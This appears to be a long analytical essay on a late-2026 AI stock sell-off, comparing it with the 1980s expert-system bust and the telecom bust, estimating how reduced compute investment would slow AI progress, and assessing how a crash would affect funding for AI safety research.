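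These totals are promises to pay over many years, and much of the money is for equipment the companies expect to use. Of the $3.1 trillion in Xu's tally, $1.7 trillion is purchase orders and $1.1 trillion is future rent. If AI earnings disappoint, the companies will still have to add each lease to their books when the building opens, so they will look more indebted just as lenders become nervous.

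The ECB also worries about circular financing, in which a chipmaker invests in a customer, lends to it or guarantees its loans, and the customer buys the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales then depend partly on its own money, and outsiders cannot tell how much customers would buy without the help. Broadcom, for example, guaranteed $31 billion of a $35 billion loan package for AI chips. The guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest and the rest pays 8.5%, but the guarantee explains only part of that gap, because the lenders without it are also repaid after the others in a default. In the 1980s, some of the shell makers' customers were also their shareholders, which was a small version of the same arrangement.

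How dangerous this is depends partly on whether one looks at the strongest companies or at the loans around them. Chicago Booth stresses that the hyperscalers are not in financial difficulty. Bank of America's analysts, whom Xu cites, expect eight leading builders to take in $3.3 trillion of operating cash from 2026 to 2028 and spend $3.7 trillion, leaving only about a ninth of their spending to be funded from outside. The ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept up with expectations. Lenders can also slow borrowing. When they demanded higher interest in July 2026, some companies postponed bond sales.

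Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued in a paper for an ECB conference that this boom has steadier backers than earlier ones. Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds supply much of the money, and they can wait twenty years for a data centre to pay off, whereas bank depositors can withdraw their money overnight. Apollo arranges loans of this kind, including Broadcom's, so the argument suits its business. The argument also applies better to buildings than to chips. Van Nieuwerburgh breaks down the $8.2 billion cost of a typical AI campus into $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for power, so more than two-thirds of the money buys equipment that will be out of date long before the twenty years are up.

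### Hardware, government and concentration

Lisp machines lost to mass-market workstations from companies such as Sun. Senator points out that today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world and fit into ordinary computing systems. Nvidia now has the volume advantage that Sun had then, so a cheaper mass-market machine is unlikely to displace it the way workstations displaced Symbolics, a Lisp machine maker. The greater risk for Nvidia is that its few large customers will buy less.

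Today, too, government affects AI investment, but no agency has the power over the hyperscalers' budgets that DARPA had over AI research in the 1980s. Officials and voters instead influence the industry through interest rates, export controls, and permits for land and electricity. According to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026), candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction won at both federal and state level in the November 2026 midterm elections, and investors took that as one more reason to sell.

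Finally, a few companies now make up much of the stock market's value. In the 1980s Symbolics dominated the market for Lisp machines, but the entire AI industry was too small for its collapse to affect investors in general. An hour before the close on 4 December 2026, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down 1.5% even though more of its members had risen than fallen, because AI companies have so much weight in the index.

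### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares had been weakening for weeks before they fell sharply. In the week to Friday 20 November, the Nasdaq composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 10% and lost all its gains for the year. That was close to its worst week since the pandemic struck in March 2020. By then Nvidia had fallen for seven weeks in a row and was down 46%, according to Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese financial news agency. That is almost the halving that Todd warned about in 2024.

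Investors had several reasons to sell. They doubted that AI spending would produce returns quickly enough, and rising interest rates were making data centres built with borrowed money more expensive. The public had turned against new data centres. Nvidia's results did not reassure them, although its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year.

In the middle of this, on Thursday 19 November, Anthropic went public at $83 a share in the largest listing ever. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, then lost 8.5% the next day, when Nvidia fell 14%.

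Nvidia's shares jumped 30% on Monday 23 November when its board brought Huang back, but Anthropic did not share in the rally. The next day Anthropic fell below its $83 IPO price for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*), and that week it went as low as $73.85. On Wednesday the split reversed. Nvidia fell 3.8%, Oracle 5% and Amazon 3%, while Anthropic gained 1% (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*).

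Anthropic's shares then recovered quickly, rising 15.9% on 30 November to a record close of $106.45 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On 3 December they closed at another record, about $121. On 4 December they touched $124.17 and then fell to $114.44 within seventeen minutes of the market opening, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026).

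Chip shares fell on the same day, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the quarter. With an hour of trading left, Nvidia and Broadcom were each down 8.1%, AMD was down 7.8%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 12%, AP reported in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Shares of SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain in Tokyo to a 7% loss.

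These companies can move in opposite directions because one company's income is another's cost. Nvidia, Broadcom and CoreWeave sell computing, and Anthropic buys it. If hyperscalers build less, chipmakers lose orders, while a company that rents computing may get it more cheaply. But a slowdown in building could also hold back Anthropic's development, market analyst Fiona Cincotta told Reuters. The same conflict exists on a smaller scale in memory chips. Micron had already sold three-quarters of what it could make in 2027. But high memory prices led customers of Ambarella, which makes image-processing chips, to cancel or delay orders, and Ambarella lost about a fifth of its value on each of two consecutive days.

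Some of the swings had little to do with AI. Huang's departure and return moved Nvidia's share price far more than the company's revenue did. Anthropic probably owed part of its recovery to index funds, which must buy a share once it joins the index they follow. MSCI, a company that compiles such indexes, added Anthropic at the close on 30 November, the day of the 15.9% jump. The analytics firm Intropic had estimated that these funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer. The German article *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) points out that Anthropic is about to join the Nasdaq 100, so index funds may buy more of its shares.

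The 1980s market was similarly split between makers of Lisp machines and sellers of mainframe tools. Someone who followed a single company in either decade could easily have misjudged the rest of the market. The split also affects safety donors, because their losses depend on which AI shares they hold.

By early December there had been a correction but not yet an investment bust. Prices had fallen steeply and partly recovered, but the hyperscalers were still on course for record spending. In one sign of caution, Nvidia, which has backed many customers' data centre loans, said it would be "disciplined and selective" about doing so in future. But the ECB cites forecasts that America's largest technology companies will spend about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

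### What today's models can do that expert systems could not

Expert systems were brittle because they depended on written rules. When the rules of the cancer program ONCOCIN gave no dose for a particular kind of patient, a specialist had to supply one.

A language model instead learns by predicting the next word in a vast quantity of text. After each attempt, the training program slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the prediction. Further training rewards the model for completing tasks well. Although nobody writes a rule for the patient that ONCOCIN's rules missed, the model can still propose a dose because it has learned from text about many similar patients and about how doctors reduce doses.

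The proposal may be wrong, though, and may look just as convincing as a correct one. Senator notes that the knowledge in these models is uncurated and may be inaccurate, and that people can hardly inspect it because it is spread over so many weights. An engineer could trace MYCIN's mistake to a particular rule, while users of a language model usually have to check the answer itself. Today's models have a much wider range than expert systems, but their errors are harder to find.

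Training also changes the economics. DEC's large maintenance staff served one company's products, and the shell makers had to build each customer's system separately. A model company pays for each round of training once and sells the improved model to customers in law, medicine, software and other fields. Venture capitalists in the 1980s thought they were buying this kind of business, and it helps to explain how Anthropic's sales could grow about tenfold in a year. Customers now pay for finished work, such as working software, that expert systems could not have produced because they were limited to their written rules.

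Senator's figures on use are more mixed. He cites the Stanford index, which found that 78% of organisations use AI for at least one function, and an MIT project, which found that 95% of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. Both findings date from 2025 or earlier, when models were much weaker. Both can be true because a company can try many uses and keep one. The failures also resemble those of the 1980s, when customers struggled to connect expert systems to their databases and fit them into daily work. Better models make this work easier but don't eliminate it.

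Today's boom has a weakness that expert systems did not, which is the cost of running the product. Once an expert system was finished, another answer cost almost nothing, whereas every answer from a language model uses chips and electricity. Competition is also pushing prices down. Models that anyone can download now come close to the leading ones at a fraction of the cost, and the price of using leading models has fallen by more than half since its peak in June 2026, according to Xu. Lower prices help customers but make the loans behind the data centres harder to repay.

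### How a useful technology can ruin its investors

A technology can succeed while its investors lose money, as happened after the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. American telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for the internet traffic they expected. Traffic grew fast, but capacity grew faster. Digging was most of the cost of laying a cable, so companies added many spare strands while the trench was open, and new equipment then let each strand carry many more signals. Prices fell, and companies could no longer pay their debts. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed six months later.

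Demand for the networks eventually caught up with supply, but by then many of the companies that built them no longer existed. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond have traced this history, and Croucher uses it to argue that the fall in AI shares reflects investors' doubts about how companies finance AI, not about AI itself. The ECB similarly warns that even if AI transforms the economy, a debt-funded boom may end in too many data centres and losses for lenders.

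The outlook for AI's lenders is worse than the parallel suggests. Fibre laid in 1999 was still useful ten years later, so whoever bought it cheaply could wait for demand. The buildings and power connections of an AI campus will last that long too, but the computing equipment, which takes most of the money, will not. If demand took five years to catch up, the owners would have to buy new chips before they could profit from it.

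This history also complicates Senator's account of the three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, where he places expert systems, a technology fails to meet inflated expectations, research money dries up, companies end their trials and researchers avoid the term AI. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology can and cannot do, and the technology becomes one component of larger systems. In explosion, the boom turns out to be justified and the technology transforms the world, as he thinks the internet did after some "growing pains". He hopes for realism and considers it by far the most likely.

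But those growing pains included the telecom bankruptcies. The internet transformed the world and wiped out many of its backers within the same few years, so an explosion of the technology does not protect its investors. Senator's categories describe what happens to a technology, and investors' returns need a separate forecast. The evidence of 2026 makes a repeat of the 1980s unlikely for the technology, because expert systems never had sales growing like Anthropic's and could improve only when people wrote more rules. The two booms look more alike financially, and today's debt makes the financial danger greater than it was then.

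A telecom-style bust would leave safety researchers in a position with no precedent in the 1980s. When companies stopped maintaining their expert systems, the programs soon became outdated and fell out of use. If an AI company failed, its models would still work, and a buyer could keep running them without the people paid to make them safe.

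## Whether less investment would slow AI itself

Today's models would keep working after an investment bust, but better ones might take longer to arrive. The longer the delay, the more time a shrunken safety field would have to recover.

### From money to better models

AI companies turn money into better models mainly by buying or renting chips to train larger models and by paying researchers to get more out of each chip. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure the researchers' success by the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the training needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when the model was released, and 2026.

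Gains in computing and efficiency multiply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. If computing grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, each year's best model gets the equivalent of 15 times as much training as the previous year's. If computing stopped growing and efficiency kept tripling, the yearly gain would be threefold. Abilities tend to rise by a similar step each time effective training doubles, so progress would continue at about 40% of its old pace.

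That figure is too optimistic, because researchers need chips to improve efficiency. They test ideas by training models, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to such experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Some improvements also help only in very large models. Epoch AI suggests that a handful of these may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, though it also thinks that most of the gain might come from better training data. By another estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A company that could no longer afford larger runs would therefore lose part of its efficiency gains too.

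### Would AI suffer more than the internet did?

One reader replying to Todd's article on AI shares argued that a bust would slow AI much more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet. Exponential growth in computing and efficiency depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people in the field, and a bust would interrupt both. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone, which a shortage of money would have harmed little because by 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash without a good way to invest it.

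The fibre-optic bust left enough spare cable for the internet to grow for years, which supports the argument that a technology can keep growing after investment falls. AI had no such spare capacity in the spring of 2026, when tight supply had pushed up the price of renting AI chips by about 30%.

Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in spending on computing would slow AI a lot. But he thought share prices could crash without such a fall, since the hyperscalers' revenue does not depend much on the business cycle. He admitted that this argument was less convincing than when he wrote the article, because companies now borrow more of the money. He also replied that past spending has already paid for much of the coming growth in computing, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and new advances might have brought investors back by then. This persuaded the reader, who now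 thought it less likely that falling investment and disappointing models would make each other worse.

Construction and delivery times support Todd's argument. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a company waits about six months for a large order of chips, one to two years for a data centre, two to three for a very large one, and four to five for a new cutting-edge chip factory. But these delays would also slow the recovery. If a chipmaker cancelled a factory in 2027, the lost capacity would affect the industry in 2031 or 2032, perhaps long after investors had regained their confidence.

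### How far the existing chips would go

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Each dollar also buys about 30% more computing power every year. These two figures allow a rough estimate of how a bust would affect AI computing.

Suppose companies' stock of computing power grows from 1 unit to 3 in a year, so they have added 2 units. If spending then froze, the same money would buy 2.6 units the next year and 3.4 the year after, raising the stock to 5.6 and then 9. The stock would have tripled again, but in two years instead of one, which is half the earlier growth rate. If spending fell by half instead, the stock would still double in two years. Both calculations assume that no chips wear out and that there is enough electricity to run them all.

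*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates a sharper slowdown because it concerns the largest training systems, not the whole stock. If companies stopped increasing their budgets, each new system would improve only as fast as chips get cheaper. Growth would fall from about 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold, roughly a quarter of the earlier rate on a log scale.

Leading developers could also take a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. In a bust, weaker firms would give up chips, and the survivors could rent them if they still had money. Without a bust, Epoch AI expects leading developers to run out of room to increase their share within a few years. Their growth would then depend on total chip production, so a later bust would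 hit them harder than an early one.

In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to limit the leading developers soon. Anthropic had signed a five-year lease for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and lenders had agreed to pay for the chips in about sixteen stages as they arrived. The lenders expected to pay out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. But this analysis predates the November sell-off, and most of the loans depend on guarantees from Broadcom. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange to sell the chips. They would probably stay in use, though perhaps not for training new models.

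### A forecast with slower growth in computing

The most detailed estimate of how less computing would affect AI progress is in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The paper measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

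Whitfill and colleagues write the horizon Y as a function of training computing C multiplied by efficiency A. Efficiency improves according to a standard formula from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the computing that researchers use for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how much harder each improvement becomes as the easy ones run out. If E grows steadily, efficiency settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of E. Training and experiments are assumed to take fixed shares of research computing, so C and E grow at the same rate, and

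growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of computing

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training computing rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45. If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the horizon.

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods, so they differ mostly in the amount of computing used. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's size suited its training data. The gains shrank slightly among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two families are a small sample.

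They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. On those forecasts, AI systems would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the old trend implied. For a success rate of 80%, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow years. If γ declines as models grow, the delays become longer.

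OpenAI's spending never falls in this scenario, so an actual bust could cause longer delays. On the other hand, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments depend only on chips and are never held up by a shortage of researchers. When they included human staff and let hiring continue, halving the growth of computing slowed progress by 45% instead of 50%. They did not account for AI systems doing research, and said their forecast would fail if AI could speed up its own development without more chips.

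### AI that does AI research

Progress is already faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues started from. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours in public models. In its 2025 paper, METR expected AI to take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

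The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks of research, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

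If AI can do the work of researchers, it might make up for a shortage of chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple formula in which research speed is the product of labour and computing for experiments, each raised to the power of one half. Under this formula, a company with half the computing for experiments would find improvements at 71% of its earlier speed, and could return to full speed by doubling its research labour. Cotra thinks AI may already have multiplied Anthropic's research labour by about ten.

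But AI systems that do research need chips too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. After a bust, a company would have to divide fewer chips between these systems and the experiments they run.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its computing for experiments as its researchers became more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. If so, a bust would slow progress more than METR's figures suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the view that labour hardly helps without more chips, because labour grew faster while computing did not. He still thinks a shortage of computing could plausibly slow progress later.

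Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, so each round of improvement would produce only about 60% of the next. With chips and staff frozen, progress would continue but gradually slow. They published this in September, before METR's assessment, and thought the gain per point was rising. In a bust today, AI's contribution to research would probably soften the slowdown without cancelling it. If the gain per point passes 15%, a bust might no longer stop the acceleration.

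### A worked example

Suppose the growth of computing halves, as it would for about two years if spending froze. The date when AI can do one-month tasks then follows from these assumptions:

- The time horizon was 27 hours on 20 November 2026.
- Without a bust, it would keep doubling every 3.6 months.
- Computing slows immediately and stays on the slower path.
- The horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of computing, as Whitfill and colleagues hold.
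- A month of work is 167 hours and a year is 2,000.

Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take nine and a half months, until September 2027. At half the speed, each doubling takes 7.2 months and the date moves to June 2028. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings. The table also shows the effect of changing some of the assumptions.

| Scenario | Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
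|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| Computing grows half as fast | 7.2 months | June 2028 | August 2030 |
| The same, but companies keep hiring researchers | 6.5 months | April 2028 | April 2030 |
| The same, but half of today's progress comes from AI research that needs no extra chips | 4.8 months | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| Computing slows only after a year | 3.6, then 7.2 months | September 2027 | August 2029 |

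In the harshest case, AI that can do one-month tasks arrives nine months late, and AI that can do one-year tasks arrives almost two years late. Progress at half today's speed would still be about as fast as it was from 2019 to 2025. A safety field that kept its staff could do a lot with two more years, but one that lost its staff would have trouble rebuilding in that time.

These dates are much less certain than they look. A horizon of 2,000 hours is far beyond anything METR has measured, and its tasks are mostly software work with checkable answers. METR (2026) also warns that a system with a 50% horizon of a given length cannot simply take over all shorter tasks, since some are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. A deeper cut in spending, or a slowdown lasting well beyond two years, would push every date back further.

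### Who would keep paying

How long a slowdown lasted would depend on who was still willing to pay for computing. Chatham House, a British research institute, expects that in a crash American AI companies would cut staff, raise prices and look for military work (*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, 2025). The Pentagon had already given contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Progress in 2026 has disproved the article's assumption that language models were reaching a plateau, but its argument about funding does not depend on that assumption.

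Chatham House thinks China is better placed to endure a crash. Its AI developers draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and the work is spread among universities, small firms and hedge funds as well as large companies. They have concentrated on cheap models and gradual improvements, so they have made fewer promises that a crash could prevent them from keeping. When Chinese AI shares fell by 40% in 2026, Chinese models kept gaining users. But surviving a crash would not necessarily put China in the lead, and in November 2026 Epoch AI was still writing about "China's compute gap".

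Military contracts could not replace today's level of private investment. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme in ten years. Allowing for inflation, that is about what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in three weeks of 2026. The US government would have to spend far more than DARPA did to sustain even one or two leading developers. Rivalry with China would give American officials a reason to do so, just as rivalry with Japan helped to start Strategic Computing.

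Judging by the 1980s, such support would be unreliable at first. DARPA cut its AI budget soon after the companies began to fail, and restored much of it only two or three years later. A delay that long would matter more now, because a year without new chips means more lost progress when abilities double every few months. Defence officials in the early 1990s also wanted usable products more than basic research. If their successors took over AI funding, they would probably keep paying for better models, but mainly for the abilities that armed forces want.

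## How safety research is paid for and how a crash would hit it

Philanthropists, AI companies and governments fund AI safety research. Philanthropists expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times what they gave in 2025. Governments appear to spend much less, and AI companies publish too little about their safety spending for anyone to work out a total. Safety researchers could not expect defence money to replace funding lost in a crash, because armed forces would mostly fund AI capabilities.

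### The philanthropists

The best overview of the donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a website for small public grants, updates regularly. The table gives the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. Many are estimates based on public statements.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna |
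| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Rich donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | More than a dozen donors, none of them dominant |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | Various |
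| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for 54% of the 2026 total. The total counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own. The total also includes work that is not strictly AI safety. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate for a programme called "AI resilience", which covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effect on young people as well as the safety of models. By November the foundation had still not published a list of these grants.

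Several of these fortunes depend on the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case, because its wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI, which *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values at about $130 billion. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (whose foundation, Schmidt Sciences, is one of the smaller funders) and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also took part. These investors may have sold some of their shares since. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved theirs into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether the stake will ever pay for safety research.

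Astralis, based in Britain and Sweden, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, nor from governments or political parties active in AI policy. By August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million for the year. Its funding rule protects its independence more than it protects against a crash, because a donor who has never worked for an AI company can still own a lot of Nvidia shares. Jan Beckers, a supporter quoted on the Astralis homepage, is a German technology investor.

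### What Good Ventures owns

Moskovitz and Tuna give through the Good Ventures Foundation, which must list its investments for the American tax authorities. Its *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 shows total assets of $5.86 billion, including $2.41 billion in shares. The largest holdings were Microsoft ($281 million), Nvidia ($278 million), the chipmaker TSMC ($226 million), Google's parent Alphabet ($193 million) and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips ($135 million). These five and eleven other chip, cloud and AI companies came to $1.49 billion, which was 62% of the shares and a quarter of total assets.

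Good Ventures' portfolio looked very different from an ordinary index fund. Its $7 million stake in Apple, then the most valuable company in the world, was about a fortieth the size of its Nvidia stake, so someone had evidently decided to bet on chips. The foundation listed no shares in Meta, Facebook's parent, although the couple's wealth came from Facebook.

A quarter probably understates the foundation's exposure to AI today. In 2023 it had another $2.3 billion in private equity, hedge funds, private loans and similar investments, and the filing does not show what those funds owned. AI shares also rose much faster than most others over the next few years. The foundation's assets had reached $7.94 billion by June 2024, according to *Good Ventures Foundation*, ProPublica's page of its tax filings. Moskovitz and Tuna also add money to the foundation from their other wealth.

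### Company budgets

AI companies do much of the world's safety research, and outsiders can only guess at its cost. OpenAI planned to spend over $40 billion on computing in 2026. If it spent 1% of that on safety research, that would be over $400 million, more than any philanthropist except Coefficient expects to give.

A company can easily promise safety research a share of its computing and later withdraw it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of very advanced AI. It dissolved the team ten months later, during an AI boom.

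A correction alone need not affect these budgets. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it went public, and it keeps that cash even if its shares later fall. An investment bust is more dangerous because a company that cannot raise more money has to choose between research that wins customers and research that doesn't. Anthropic's safety research would be exposed to that choice, since it will stay inside the company, separate from the new charitable fund.

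The companies also give some money and computing to outside researchers. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Donated computing holds up well in a crash because its usefulness doesn't depend on Nvidia's share price. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI companies, has promised $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023, but the fund made no grants in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

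### Government money

Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. The European Union's AI Office had more than a hundred staff in 2025, but it mainly applies the EU's AI Act rather than doing research.

Governments also give grants to outside researchers, though not on the scale of the large donors. The British institute's Alignment Project has a little over £27 million. AI Forge, which DARPA and America's National Science Foundation run with CAISI's help, offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as controlling AI systems and understanding what happens inside them. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a philanthropic grant of $160 million to Resolution, which is more than either programme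 provides.

The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as charities. Some of the funding for public safety research programs therefore comes from industry, and a crash could shrink it.

Governments do not hold AI shares, so a correction would not automatically reduce their funding for safety research. But DARPA's cuts in the 1980s show that public funding can fall along with the market. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, doubts that governments will move fast enough. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He thinks philanthropists should build up a pool of experts until regulators are ready to hire them.

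### Anthropic's promised shares

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 could eventually bring in far more than all the current donors give. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three separate promises, all in shares:

- The company has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a baseline, reportedly the $83 listing price.
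- About half the employees have pledged shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for one for newer staff.
- The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own shares. The company's listing documents call these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

The technology site TechCrunch estimated that the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. That is about 1.64 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.64 billion. The table shows the total, calculated the same way, at other prices from the first weeks of trading.

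| Share price | Fund, employees and match | Founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (lowest point, late November) | $121 billion | $100 billion |
| $83 (listing price) | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $87.64 (23 November) | $144 billion | $118 billion |
| About $121 (3 December) | $199 billion | $163 billion |

Between the low in late November and the close on 3 December, the value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match rose by about $77 billion, roughly forty times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety this year. On 4 December the shares came within 33 cents of $124.50, the price at which the board could add more to the fund.

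Hardly any of this can reach a charity yet. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days, though the restriction may end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter 2027 results. The founders may have to wait up to a year for most of theirs. Some employees' gifts will then go into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. The company has not said when the Public Benefit Fund will start paying out. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks AI donors may give faster than earlier ones, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

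Only part of the money is meant for safety. Anthropic has named AI's effect on jobs as one possible use of its fund, and its employees are also interested in global health and animal welfare. If donors paid out 10% of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match each year, and 5% of that payout went to AI safety, safety researchers would get about $600 million a year at the lowest share price in the table and $1 billion at the highest. Both percentages are guesses. The 10% comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who used it in May 2026 to predict $37 billion a year in new giving from AI fortunes. It is twice what American law requires of a private foundation.

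Shareholders pay for the employee match because the company gives shares, which uses little cash now but reduces every other shareholder's stake. According to Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Anthropic reported the match to prospective investors as a non-cash expense. After a crash, investors might press the company to offer new staff a less generous match.

Donors and charities are already acting on the expected money. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. Berger said Coefficient might grow a lot because it wanted to "spend faster in response to these trends". BlueDot has grown from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. A crash before the spring of 2027 would take away the expected money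 before anyone received it, but after some people had been hired because of it.

### The FTX precedent

The closest precedent for a crash in safety funding is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had started a charity called the Future Fund that February, and by September it had awarded more than $160 million to projects on AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns. The fund's staff resigned within days of the collapse and warned that many promised grants would probably not be paid. Some recipients also had to pay money back. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, returned $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

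FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. The bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million and used the money to repay customers, according to Fortune (2025). The investment had done well, but it had to be sold because FTX's other business had failed, and the buyers got the much larger gains that came later. Donors who have to sell in a crisis also miss the recovery that follows.

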